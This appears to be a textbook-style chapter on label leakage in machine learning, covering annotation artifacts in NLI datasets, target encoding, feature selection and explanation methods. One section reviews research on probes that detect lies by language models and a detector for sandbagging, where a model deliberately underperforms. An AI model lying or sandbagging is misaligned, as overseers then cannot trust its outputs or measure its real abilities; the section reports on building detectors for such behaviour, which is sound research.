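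Do and colleagues prefer the continuous test for a similar reason, because it resembles how hospitals monitor patients. It still includes the easy hours before discharge, but the model would have to make predictions in those hours too. The unmatched AUROC of 0.84 measures performance over all hours of a stay. The matched AUROC, about 0.78, measures performance when both groups have spent a similar amount of time in intensive care, which is more useful to a doctor deciding which of two recently admitted patients to examine first.

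## Text written by someone who was given the label

In many language datasets, the builders choose the label first, then ask a person or a language model to write text that fits it. Word choice is then a noisy function of the label, k(y, e), where y is the label and e includes the writer's habits.

### Sentences written to order

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "neutral" if it might be true, and "contradiction" if it must be false.

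A widely used dataset for this task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has about 570,000 such pairs. Its builders took photo captions as premises, showed them to crowd workers and asked for three hypotheses per caption, one for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reproduce the example from the workers' instructions, which used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

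| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The task should require reading both sentences. A hypothesis about pets on a couch contradicts this caption but would fit another, so someone who sees only the hypothesis should do no better than chance.

But workers who write many such sentences develop shortcuts. For example, sleeping rules out almost anything people do in photos, so a sentence about someone asleep contradicts nearly any caption. Gururangan and colleagues found words in SNLI that point to several such habits:

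| Label | Typical words | Probable shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors | Replace a specific word with a general one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, because | Add a detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Deny the activity or swap the subject |

"Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photos show dogs. Some of the words also appear in the instructions' example, which may have prompted the workers to use them.

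No single word reveals many labels. The five words most indicative of contradiction each appear in at most 3.2% of the contradictions. But there are many such words, and length is also a clue, since 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral one has nine. Together, these weak cues reveal more than any one of them does alone.

### Models that saw only the hypothesis

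Gururangan and colleagues measured the total effect by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. This is a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label. The classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

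An accuracy of 67% sets a minimum for how much the hypotheses reveal. Three equally common labels have 1.58 bits of uncertainty. A model that is right 67% of the time leaves at most H(0.33) bits about whether its guess is correct, plus one bit about which of the other two labels is true when it is wrong:

0.91 + 0.33 × 1 = 1.24

The hypothesis alone must therefore carry at least 0.34 bits about the label.

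Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
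| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled in from older annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science exam answers, which people then labelled | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules that altered sentences, which people then labelled | 56.9% | 56.9% |

For each word, Poliak and colleagues also calculated what share of the hypotheses containing it had a given label. "Nobody" appeared in 52 SNLI hypotheses, all of them contradictions, and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions.

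As expected, the largest relative gains were on the two datasets whose writers had been given the label. But the gain on SPR was still 21 points, although nobody wrote its sentences to fit a label. Many SPR hypotheses state that something in the premise was, for example, sentient. The model had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is world knowledge rather than a trace of the labelling. In another dataset, FN+, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases. Bad replacements tended to produce both ungrammatical sentences and the label "not entailed", so grammaticality predicted the label. A partial-input baseline detects all three kinds of dependence but cannot tell them apart.

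### Does a full model use the shortcut?

Gururangan and colleagues next divided the test pairs into those their baseline had labelled correctly ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). The best of three models given both sentences correctly labelled 93.4% of the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Pairs without an obvious cue may also be harder to reason about, and 72.7% is still more than twice the accuracy of guessing. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make the objection with a thought experiment in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A student who sees only the hypotheses has to learn the cues, but might learn the real task if given both sentences.

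To test this, they chose 300 SNLI pairs that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, kept each hypothesis, and rewrote its premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was walking the ox through a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis. They changed the premise so that she rode the ox through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true.

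A model that relied on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong. The full RoBERTa model, given both sentences, was right on 73% of the edited pairs on average, so it was clearly using the premise. A word-counting model also given both sentences was right on only 16%.

Still, the result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. RoBERTa scored 91% on ordinary SNLI pairs but only 42% on the edited pairs whose label had changed from neutral to entailment. The drop may come partly from reliance on cues and partly from the new captions being unlike those in the training data. Srikanth and Rudinger acknowledge that cues can mislead models, and treat a strong partial-input baseline as a warning that a full model might be ignoring the context.

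The opposite edit, which changes the cue and leaves the correct answer alone, gives more direct evidence that a model relies on the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses this edit to test AI models that judge where another AI system's work went wrong. It moves one cue within the record of that work and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

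### Cues that no half of the input contains

A weak partial-input baseline does not prove that a dataset is clean, either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding one of three code words (A, C or E) to each premise and another (B, D or F) to each hypothesis. Each pair of code words stood for a label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
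|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, either code word alone has zero mutual information with the label, but the two together determine it. A model given both sentences can score 100% using only the code words.

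Feng and colleagues also looked for cues of this kind in the real SNLI data. They gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the pairs the model had got wrong. One of these pairs had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera". Children near a camera were usually smiling in the training data, so the model could now guess a contradiction.

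They regard such a word as useless to a human, though a person might well guess that children smile for photographs. Gururangan and colleagues' own counts provide a clearer example. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the labels are equally common, a hypothesis with this property is an entailment about 96% of the time, and nobody could detect the property from the hypothesis alone. Part of this pattern is legitimate, since removing words from a sentence often leaves something the sentence implies.

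### When a language model does the writing

Language models now write much of the text that crowd workers used to write, and they can leave stronger traces of the label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the instructions from SNLI, had them write new hypotheses for a third of its training captions, and then trained a classifier on the hypotheses from each writer.

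| Writer | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

By the same calculation as before, GPT-4's hypotheses carry at least 1.30 of the label's 1.58 bits. GPT-4 repeated ideas far more than people did: "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 22% of its roughly 44,500 contradictions, whereas crowd workers used "sleeping" in about 3% of theirs. A classifier trained only on the crowd workers' sentences correctly labeled 88% of GPT-4's, compared with 72% of new sentences by crowd workers. GPT-4 seems to have used many of the same shortcuts, but more consistently.

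Checking the labels by hand would not have exposed this. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample of GPT-4's pairs and 93% in a sample from SNLI. Each of GPT-4's contradictions can be valid on its own, and the problem is visible only when one reads many of them together.

More recent benchmarks have similar faults. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, examined datasets that pair a true answer with a false one. They trained a logistic regression using only six surface features of each answer, which measure things like negation, hedging and length, and not the question. On HaluEval QA, a benchmark of made-up answers by language models, the AUROC was 0.973. The false answers in it average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the true ones. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come from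 HaluEval QA.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.715, mostly because true answers contain more negations. This difference is partly legitimate, since the right answer to a question based on a false belief is often "no". But a classifier can use the negations to predict the label without any information about the facts.

### Removing cues from a dataset

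Deleting examples that contain a known cue can create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would indicate that a pair was not a contradiction.

Namjoo and colleagues guard against this by retraining the classifier after each deletion. Their method ranks the answer pairs by how strongly they support the pattern the classifier has learned, and deletes the top one. If a cue had reversed its meaning, the retrained classifier would score higher, which would trigger further deletions. Once the AUROC is down to 0.53, the method restores any pairs it can without exceeding that limit. For TruthfulQA, 476 of the 790 pairs remained, with an AUROC of 0.528.

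This score is low partly because the same six features guided the deletions. A more independent test used 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedges and greater length usually found in true ones. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers to recognize true answers from the internal representations of language models. Five did significantly better on the reversed pairs after training on the cleaned set instead of the full one. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 improved from 27% to 45%. Training on random subsets of 476 pairs did not help it, so the smaller size of the cleaned set was not the reason. But 45% is still below the 50% expected from guessing, so that classifier probably still relied on some misleading cues. On 131 pairs written without regard to such cues, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine.

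### Masking the diagnosis in synthetic counselling dialogues

Some generated datasets have medical labels. *Note2Narr* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned counsellors' notes on 224 Chinese university students into 981 invented dialogues between a student and a counsellor. A language model wrote the dialogues under constraints that included the student's diagnosis. A supervising model checked each exchange against the psychological label and could rewrite it if they did not match. Researchers could use the dialogues to develop screening software without access to real conversations.

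Classifiers predicted 19 labels, each combining a diagnosis and a severity. The best one averaged an AUROC of 0.739 on the dialogues of 45 held-out students, compared with 0.604 for the best model that used only structured facts such as grades and family circumstances.

Chen and colleagues then audited the dialogues for leakage. They searched for label codes such as D01S2, the names of label fields and complete label texts, and found none. No student appeared in both the training and test sets. They also searched for the label in ordinary language. In the dialogues of 14 students (6%), one of the student's true diagnoses appeared within eight characters of a severity term, as in "moderate depression". Phrases such as "diagnosed with" appeared in the dialogues of 47 students (21%).

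To find out how much the classifiers depended on this wording, Chen and colleagues masked disease names, severity terms and diagnostic phrases, then repeated the test with the same students and settings.

| Classifier | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.733 | 0.359 | 0.364 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.739 | 0.738 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
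| Naive Bayes | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| Complement naive Bayes | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.315 | 0.315 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision across thresholds and is more informative than accuracy when positive cases are rare, as they were here. Neither measure changed by more than 0.005.

Chen and colleagues conclude that explicit diagnostic wording was not the only source of the classifiers' performance, and the results support this conclusion. But the test could hardly have shown a large effect. If the flagged students were spread evenly, only about three of the 45 test students had an explicit diagnosis in their dialogues, and about nine had a diagnostic phrase.

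Masking also removes only the words on a list. A model told to portray moderate depression may give the student poor sleep, short answers and missed classes, and masking would leave all of these in the text. Some of these details come from the counsellor's notes and are real evidence about the student. Others may be there only because the model knew the diagnosis, and would not appear in a real student's conversation.

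A second check has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues shuffled the training students' labels 200 times, and the average AUROC fell to 0.509. This rules out chance as an explanation, but it can't show whether the link between text and label is legitimate or leaked, because shuffling breaks both kinds of link.

A more direct test would be to generate a second set of dialogues from the same notes, with the diagnosis removed from the notes and hidden from both the writer and the supervisor. If classifiers did equally well on the new set, knowledge of the diagnosis would not explain their performance.

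### Lies told on instruction

Researchers who want to detect lies by AI models need labeled examples, and a simple way to get them is to tell a model to lie. Many lie detectors are probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while it answers. Those activations also reflect what the model was told to do, so a probe can learn to predict the label by recognizing the instruction instead of the lie.

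von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered factual questions truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely in a role such as flat-earther or medieval physician. The system prompt, the opening instruction that assigns the role, therefore revealed the label perfectly. To remove this cue, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same role-play prompt and ran the probes again. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

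| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful, with another training method | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Instructions to be honest or deceptive, then the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| True and false statements after the same kind of request | 0.90 | 0.89 |
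| True and false answers to an identical prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The last two probes were trained on data whose prompts did not reveal the label, and their scores barely changed. The other four probes' scores fell by 0.10 to 0.57.

The loss of the prompt cue cannot explain all of this. A probe that relied only on that cue would fall to 0.5, but two probes fell below 0.5, so they were ranking false answers as more truthful than true ones. In the second test, the true answers also went against the assigned role, and the model was less likely to produce them. A probe that had learned to associate truth with obedience or with likely wording would therefore rank the false answers higher.

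To test the first possibility, von Klinski and colleagues asked for sums in a given format, then paired a correct answer in the wrong format with a wrong answer in the right one. The probe trained on identical prompts had looked robust, but its AUROC on this test was 0.03 because removing one cue from its training data had left another in place.

They then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer wrongly, paired with both an obedient false answer and a disobedient true one. It scored 0.98 in both role-play tests and 1.00 on the format test. The perfect score is unsurprising because they designed the training data to break that association. They expect other cues to remain.

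Varying the wording of the instructions does not remove this leakage. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, and tuned their detectors on a separate set of prompts. This stops a detector from memorizing particular sentences, but it could still learn features that the instructions to lie share. They used the dataset mainly to compare detectors, partly because a model playing a role may not be lying in the strict sense of contradicting its own belief.

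They also trained models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's sex, without any instruction in the prompt. The test compared the models' answers to questions about the secret with their answers to similar questions that they had no reason to answer falsely. Detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Three detectors that used activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. The missing instruction may explain some of the drop, but the kind of lie also changed.

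The writer's identity can also leak the label, much as patient numbers revealed which group a mammogram came from. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried to detect from the text of a model's answers whether it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Their detector caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the test included texts from several models, but 2% when honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. It could also tell two models apart when both were answering honestly.

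## Features and feature choices that the modelling code derives from labels

The analyst's own code can introduce a leak into a table that had none, by computing a feature from the labels or by using the labels of the test rows to decide which features to keep.

### Target encoding

Many models accept only numbers, so an analyst has to convert a column such as "postal code". Giving every code its own yes-or-no column works for ten codes but becomes unwieldy for ten thousand. Micci-Barreca (2001), in *A preprocessing scheme for high-cardinality categorical attributes in classification and prediction problems*, proposed replacing each category with a blend of two averages: the share of positive labels in that category and the share in the whole dataset. This is target encoding, and its usual formula is

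encoding = (k + mμ) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of rows in the category, k is the number of those rows with a positive label, and μ is the share of positive labels overall. Smoothing with strength m has the same effect as adding m rows whose labels average μ. In a dataset where half the labels are positive, a category with five rows, three of them positive, has an encoding of 3/5 = 0.60 without smoothing (m = 0) and (3 + 2.5)/10 = 0.55 with m = 5. Smoothing matters most for small categories. With m = 5, the encoding of a category that consists of a single positive row drops from 1.00 to 0.58.

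Target encoding is popular because it works well. Pargent, Pfisterer and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning*, compared several ways of encoding features with many categories, and versions of target encoding with some form of smoothing consistently did best. Very small categories are common in such features. Hernández (2026), in *When is simple target encoding optimal?*, estimated that 17% to 42% of test rows in click logs and a set of book numbers fall in categories that appear at most once in the training data.

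Target encoding can go wrong in two ways, which have opposite effects on the test score. If the analyst encodes the table before splitting it, each test row's encoding contains that row's own label, and the score is too high. Korkmaz added a leaking column of this kind to the simulated patients, using one line of code to target-encode the patient number.

If the analyst splits the table first but counts each training row's own label in its encoding, the test labels stay out of the features, but the model learns to rely too heavily on the encoded column. *CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case in which every row has its own category and the labels are coin tosses. A training row's encoding is then (1 + mμ)/(1 + m) if its label is positive and mμ/(1 + m) if it is negative, so a single cut-off classifies the training set perfectly. A new row's category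 does not appear in the training set, so its encoding is always μ, and the test score correctly shows an accuracy of 50%.

### Leaving out a row's own label

An obvious fix for the second error is leave-one-out encoding, which encodes each row as the average label of the other rows in its category. The table shows the result for the five-row category, along with the method that Prokhorenkova and colleagues use instead, with m = 1 and μ = 0.5.

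| Row | Label | Plain average | Leave-one-out | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | positive | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | negative | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 4 | negative | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 5 | positive | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New row | unknown | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

In a category with five rows, three of them positive, each positive row has two positives among the other four labels, so its leave-one-out encoding is 0.50. Each negative row has three positives among the other four, so its encoding is 0.75. The encoding therefore reveals every training label in this category, with the lower value marking the positive rows.

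Each row's encoding leaves out that row's own label but still reveals it, because all five encodings start from the same total of three positives and each subtracts its own row's label. Rows that had a 1 subtracted have lower values, so a model trained on them would learn that low values mean positive, the opposite of what the encoding is supposed to convey. That rule would be useless for new rows, which all have the value 0.60. Smoothing narrows the gap between the two values to 1/(n − 1 + m) but doesn't eliminate it.

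CatBoost, a widely used program for boosted decision trees, avoids this with ordered statistics:

1. It puts the training rows in a random order.
2. It encodes each row using only the rows of the same category that come earlier in that order. The first row has no predecessors, so its encoding is μ.
3. It encodes new rows using all the training rows.

In the table, three rows in the same category come before row 4, and two of them are positive, so row 4's encoding is (2 + 0.5)/(3 + 1) = 0.63. No cut-off in the last column separates the positive rows from the negative ones. Some other row orders would separate them, but only by chance.

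Rows early in the order have very noisy encodings, so CatBoost generates several random orders and picks one of them for each new tree. Its ordered mode also applies the same principle to boosting, where each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Those errors look too small on rows that the earlier trees learned from, so CatBoost estimates a row's error with models trained only on the rows that precede it in the random order used for the encoding.

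Prokhorenkova and colleagues tested the alternatives on eight datasets, keeping everything else in CatBoost the same. They measured log loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the true label. The table gives the increase in test log loss relative to ordered statistics for four of the datasets. The "separate rows" method sets aside part of the training data only for calculating the encodings.

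| Dataset | Own label included | Leave-one-out | Separate rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.1% | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 40% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Internet | 33% | 27% | 2.6% |
| Upselling | 57% | 3.9% | 1.6% |

Leave-one-out encoding was worse than ordered statistics on all eight datasets, and on Adult it was also worse than the plain average, which includes the row's own label. Adult's categories are all large, so a row's own label hardly changes the plain average. But leave-one-out encoding still produces exactly two values per category, one for each label, and a decision tree can separate them however close they are.

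A third remedy, out-of-fold encoding, divides the training rows into folds and encodes each fold using the labels in the others. *TabPrep* (2026), which describes a package for preparing tables, uses this method for training rows and uses the full training set to encode test rows. Rows of the same category in the same fold have the same encoding, so it cannot separate their labels. Some of the reversal remains between folds, since a fold with many positives leaves fewer in the others, but chance differences between folds largely hide it.

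The scikit-learn library has out-of-fold encoding built in. Its documentation page *Target Encoder’s Internal Cross fitting* demonstrates it on 50,000 artificial rows with one useful category column and two useless ones, one of which has a nearly unique value in each row. With out-of-fold encoding, a linear model explained 80% of the label's variance on the training rows and 79% on the test rows. When each row's own label was used in its encoding, the figures were 86% and 63%, because the model gave too much weight to the useless columns. The code for the two versions is almost the same. Calling `fit_transform` on the training rows uses the folds, while calling `fit` and then `transform` skips them without warning.

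Such a small difference is easy to miss when reading code, though software can automate some of this checking. Another option is to test the code by running it. Volkova, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *TabDAG*, had a language model write thousands of small programs that compute features. Their system changes the label of a single training row and checks that the row's features stay the same. Among the failures they could inspect, this check had rejected 16 programs written in their restricted format, compared with 89 and 59 in two freer formats.

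The check would also catch subtler mistakes, such as a value of μ that includes the row's own label. But leave-one-out encoding would pass it, since changing a row's label never affects that row's encoding. Detecting that leak requires comparing labels and encodings across all the rows of a category.

### How much encoding before the split adds

Encoding the table before the split is the more serious error for anyone relying on the test score. Sharma measured the effects of this and four other mistakes on eight datasets, using three kinds of model and five random splits. In each of the 600 paired comparisons, the same model ran on the same split with and without one of the mistakes. Roth tested some of the same mistakes on a much larger collection of datasets.

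| Mistake | Sharma: AUROC points added (95% interval) | Roth: AUROC points added |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding before the split | 2.42 (0.62 to 4.89) | 2.1 |
| Choosing features before the split | 1.93 (0.63 to 3.39) | 0.1 to 1.8 |
| Scaling before the split | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.0 |

One point is 0.01 AUROC. Scaling shifts and stretches each column to a common range. Scaling before the split uses the test rows' features but not their labels, which probably explains why it made no difference. Sharma found that filling in missing values with the column's median before the split also made no difference.

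For the encoding test, Sharma added a column of random categories, with about five rows in each, to every dataset. The column was unrelated to the label, so a model could gain from it only through leakage. The gain averaged 2.42 points but varied widely between datasets. On five of the eight, the models already had an AUROC above 0.95, and the leak added 0.4 points on average. On the other three it added an average of 5.7 points, including 9.8 on a survey about extramarital affairs.

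Sharma also varied the category size, using logistic regression as the model. The middle column below gives the theoretical AUROC of the leaking feature on its own, assuming equal-sized categories and balanced labels. Each row's encoding is then (j + y)/n, where n is the category size, y is the row's own label, and j is the number of positives among the other n − 1 rows in its category.

| Rows per category | AUROC of the column alone, in theory | Points added in Sharma's test |
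|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 5.87 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

With two rows per category, a column of pure noise would rank test cases about as well as many published medical models. The noise column adds much less to a model that already has good features.

Roth's average gain of 2.1 points comes from 1,208 datasets that already had category columns, and the score rose in 80% of them. Replacing categories with arbitrary numbers before the split, without using labels, added only 0.06 points. Unlike Sharma's categories, real ones can be informative, so the two averages could have differed more.

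### Was Sharma's baseline too low?

In the correct version of the encoding test, Sharma used leave-one-out encoding for the training rows. If models learned a reversed rule from it, they would have done worse on the test rows, making the leak look larger than it was. Readers cannot check this from the published figures, because Sharma reports the AUROC of an ordinary pipeline on each dataset and the difference each mistake made, but not the score of the leave-one-out version.

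The design makes a large bias unlikely when the categories are small. Suppose labels are balanced and each category has two rows. Without smoothing, a row's leave-one-out encoding is then the other row's label, which is right for both rows if their labels match and wrong for both if they differ. With random categories, the two cases are equally common, so the encoding has no relation to the label overall. The same cancellation happens across many categories of five or ten rows. A model can exploit the reversed encodings only if it can tell which category a row belongs to, and Sharma's models received only the encoding.

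With a few large categories, the encoding can reveal the category. The smallest dataset, Iris, has 150 rows, so at fifty rows per category it has only about three categories, whose averages will usually differ enough to tell them apart. A model could then learn the reversed rule and do worse on the test rows. The measured effect at that size is only 0.61 points, and a small drop in the baseline on a few datasets could account for much of it, so it is much less reliable than the 5.87 points at the other end of the table.

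A third pipeline without the random column would measure the bias directly. The column contains no real information, so a model trained without it is the right baseline.

### Choosing features with all the labels

An analyst can also leak labels by using them to choose features, even if no feature's values are computed from them. Suppose a study has 20 patients, half of them with a disease, and records 1,000 yes-or-no measurements for each patient, all generated by coin tosses. The analyst keeps every measurement that matches the diagnosis in at least 15 of the 20 patients. About 21 measurements will meet this threshold by chance.

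The analyst then sets aside five patients as a test set. The 21 measurements were chosen using all 20 patients, including these five, so each measurement matches a test patient's diagnosis about 77% of the time. A majority vote of the 21 would be right for more than 99% of test patients, even though every measurement is noise. If the analyst had set the five patients aside first and chosen measurements using only the other 15, the vote would have been right half the time.

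None of the 21 columns meets Definition 2, because nobody computed a measurement from a diagnosis. The analyst used the labels only to decide which columns to keep:

S ← A(X, y)

The selection method A chooses the list of columns S using the whole table X and all the labels y, including those of the test patients. An audit of where each column's values came from would not reveal this leak. Repeating the selection within each training set prevents it, because A then never uses the test labels.

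Sharma's version of this mistake added 150 to 300 columns of noise to each dataset, then kept the 25 columns most strongly related to the label. Choosing those columns using all the labels added about 2.5 points for logistic regression and for a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar training rows. It added 0.7 points for random forests, perhaps because they can ignore useless columns.

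The effect on Iris was 4.9 points. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the correct version must have scored 0.951 or less, whereas the ordinary pipeline without the noise columns scored 0.991. The noise columns therefore made the task harder even when the analysis was done correctly, and Sharma's 1.93-point figure applies to a search through many such columns.

Roth found that selecting features before the split added 0.1 points on 72 ordinary datasets. On 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, it added 1.8 points on average and up to 10. The mistake is most dangerous in fields such as genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen people.

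### Choosing features separately for each case

Some programs select different features for each row, usually to explain a prediction. For example, a program might highlight the words in a patient's notes that count most towards a diagnosis. If the program has access to the true label when it selects features, the selection can reveal the label.

Suppose two tests for a disease are each right 80% of the time, independently, and half of all patients have the disease. Both tests are right for 64% of patients, both are wrong for 4%, and they disagree for 32%. Someone who sees both results has to guess when they disagree, so the best possible accuracy is 64% + 16% = 80%. Suppose instead that a program shows only the result that best supports the true diagnosis, which is the correct one whenever the tests disagree. Someone who trusts that single result is right for 64% + 32% = 96% of patients.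 One result seems more accurate than two because the program hides the evidence against the true diagnosis.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that label leakage can happen with explanation methods that score each feature by its effect on one chosen class. Popular methods such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM work this way. If the chosen class is the true label, the top-ranked features can predict it better than all the features together. In their example, a patient's discharge note contains the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", the patient's chance of returning to hospital could appear to be 80% instead of 55%.

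They tested seven such methods on heart recordings, images of the retina and discharge notes. For each method, they kept only the highest-ranked features of each case and measured how well a separate model could predict the label from them. They trained that model on cases with randomly hidden features, so it could not adapt to any one method's selections. On all three datasets, for many of the methods, the model predicted the label better from the selected features than from the full set.

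This could also happen if the model handled short inputs better. Jethani and colleagues therefore ran two more methods, which do not use the true label and look for features that preserve the model's probabilities for all classes. In theory, the features these methods select cannot outperform the full set, so any improvement must come from errors in the model. The improvements were smaller than those of the seven methods, and they concluded that leakage was the main cause. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive, because the methods select different features and the model may make larger errors on some selections than on others.

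Using the model's predicted class instead of the true label stops the leak, but the explanation can still mislead. In the two-test example, a program that has to guess when the tests disagree would show only the result that supports its guess, so the guess would seem 80% certain when it has a 50% chance of being right.

### When the selector never sees the label

The choice of features can reveal the label even if the program that makes the choice has access only to the features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) discusses an earlier system for recognizing handwritten digits. It consisted of a selector, which received the whole image and picked one pixel, and a predictor, which received only that pixel. The developers trained the two together, and the system recognized digits as accurately as it would have from the full image. The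 selector had learned to recognize the digit and encode it in its choice of pixel, for example by picking a pixel in one place for every 3 and in another for every 7.

Passing on the answer in this way doesn't inflate the test score. The system would recognize new digits just as well, since the selector needs only the image. But it would be wrong to conclude that one pixel is enough to identify a digit.

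Oosterhuis and colleagues define label leakage in such a system by comparing two probabilities. A selector has no label leakage if, for every possible selection S,

P(y | x_S) = P(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

Here x_S stands for the values of the selected features. The left side is the probability of the label given those values alone. The right side is the probability of the label given those values and the fact that this selector chose to show them. If that fact changes the probability of any label, the choice itself contains information about the label.

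Their example has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are independent coin tosses with values 0 and 1. The label is their sum.

| x₁ | x₂ | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Knowing only that x₁ = 1 leaves the sum equally likely to be 1 or 2. But this selector shows x₁ only when both features are 1, so anyone who also knows the selector's rule can be certain that the sum is 2. The same reasoning works for the other three rows, so the predictor is always right, although it receives an average of only 0.75 features per case.

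The example also has what Oosterhuis and colleagues call feature leakage, because the selection reveals the values of hidden features. When x₁ is 1, the selector shows x₁ alone if x₂ is also 1 but not if x₂ is 0, so when we see only x₁ = 1, we can infer that x₂ is 1. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows. The selector in the table fails this condition because its choice to show x₁ alone depends on the hidden value of x₂.

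The same condition explains the problem with the two medical tests, where the choice depended on the true diagnosis. To meet this condition, Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a selector that starts with no information and reveals features in steps. At each step, the values already revealed are all it uses to determine whether to stop and what to reveal next. It can never hide a value again, so the values that remain hidden cannot have affected the selection.

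For the sum of two coin tosses, such a selector might start by revealing x₁. Whether the value is 0 or 1, two sums remain equally likely, so a predictor that stops there is right half the time. To be right every time, it needs both features in every case.

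## Testing each feature for dependence on the label

An analyst can look for leaking features before training a model by measuring how strongly each column depends on the label. Good models usually combine many features, so a single column that predicts the label almost perfectly deserves a closer look. Dependence alone does not prove that a column leaks, because legitimate features depend on the label too.

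### Correlation, AUROC and R²

The simplest statistic is the correlation between a feature x and the label y:

r = cov(x, y) / (s_x s_y)

The covariance, cov(x, y), is the average product of the two variables' differences from their averages, and s_x and s_y are their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 or −1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 when there is no straight-line trend. Correlation can only be computed on numbers, so many programs skip text columns. Guts's *Target Leakage in ML* gives an example that such a program would miss. In a table of phone subscribers, the label is gender, and another column holds customer groups such as "M18-25" and "F40-60", whose first letter gives the gender.

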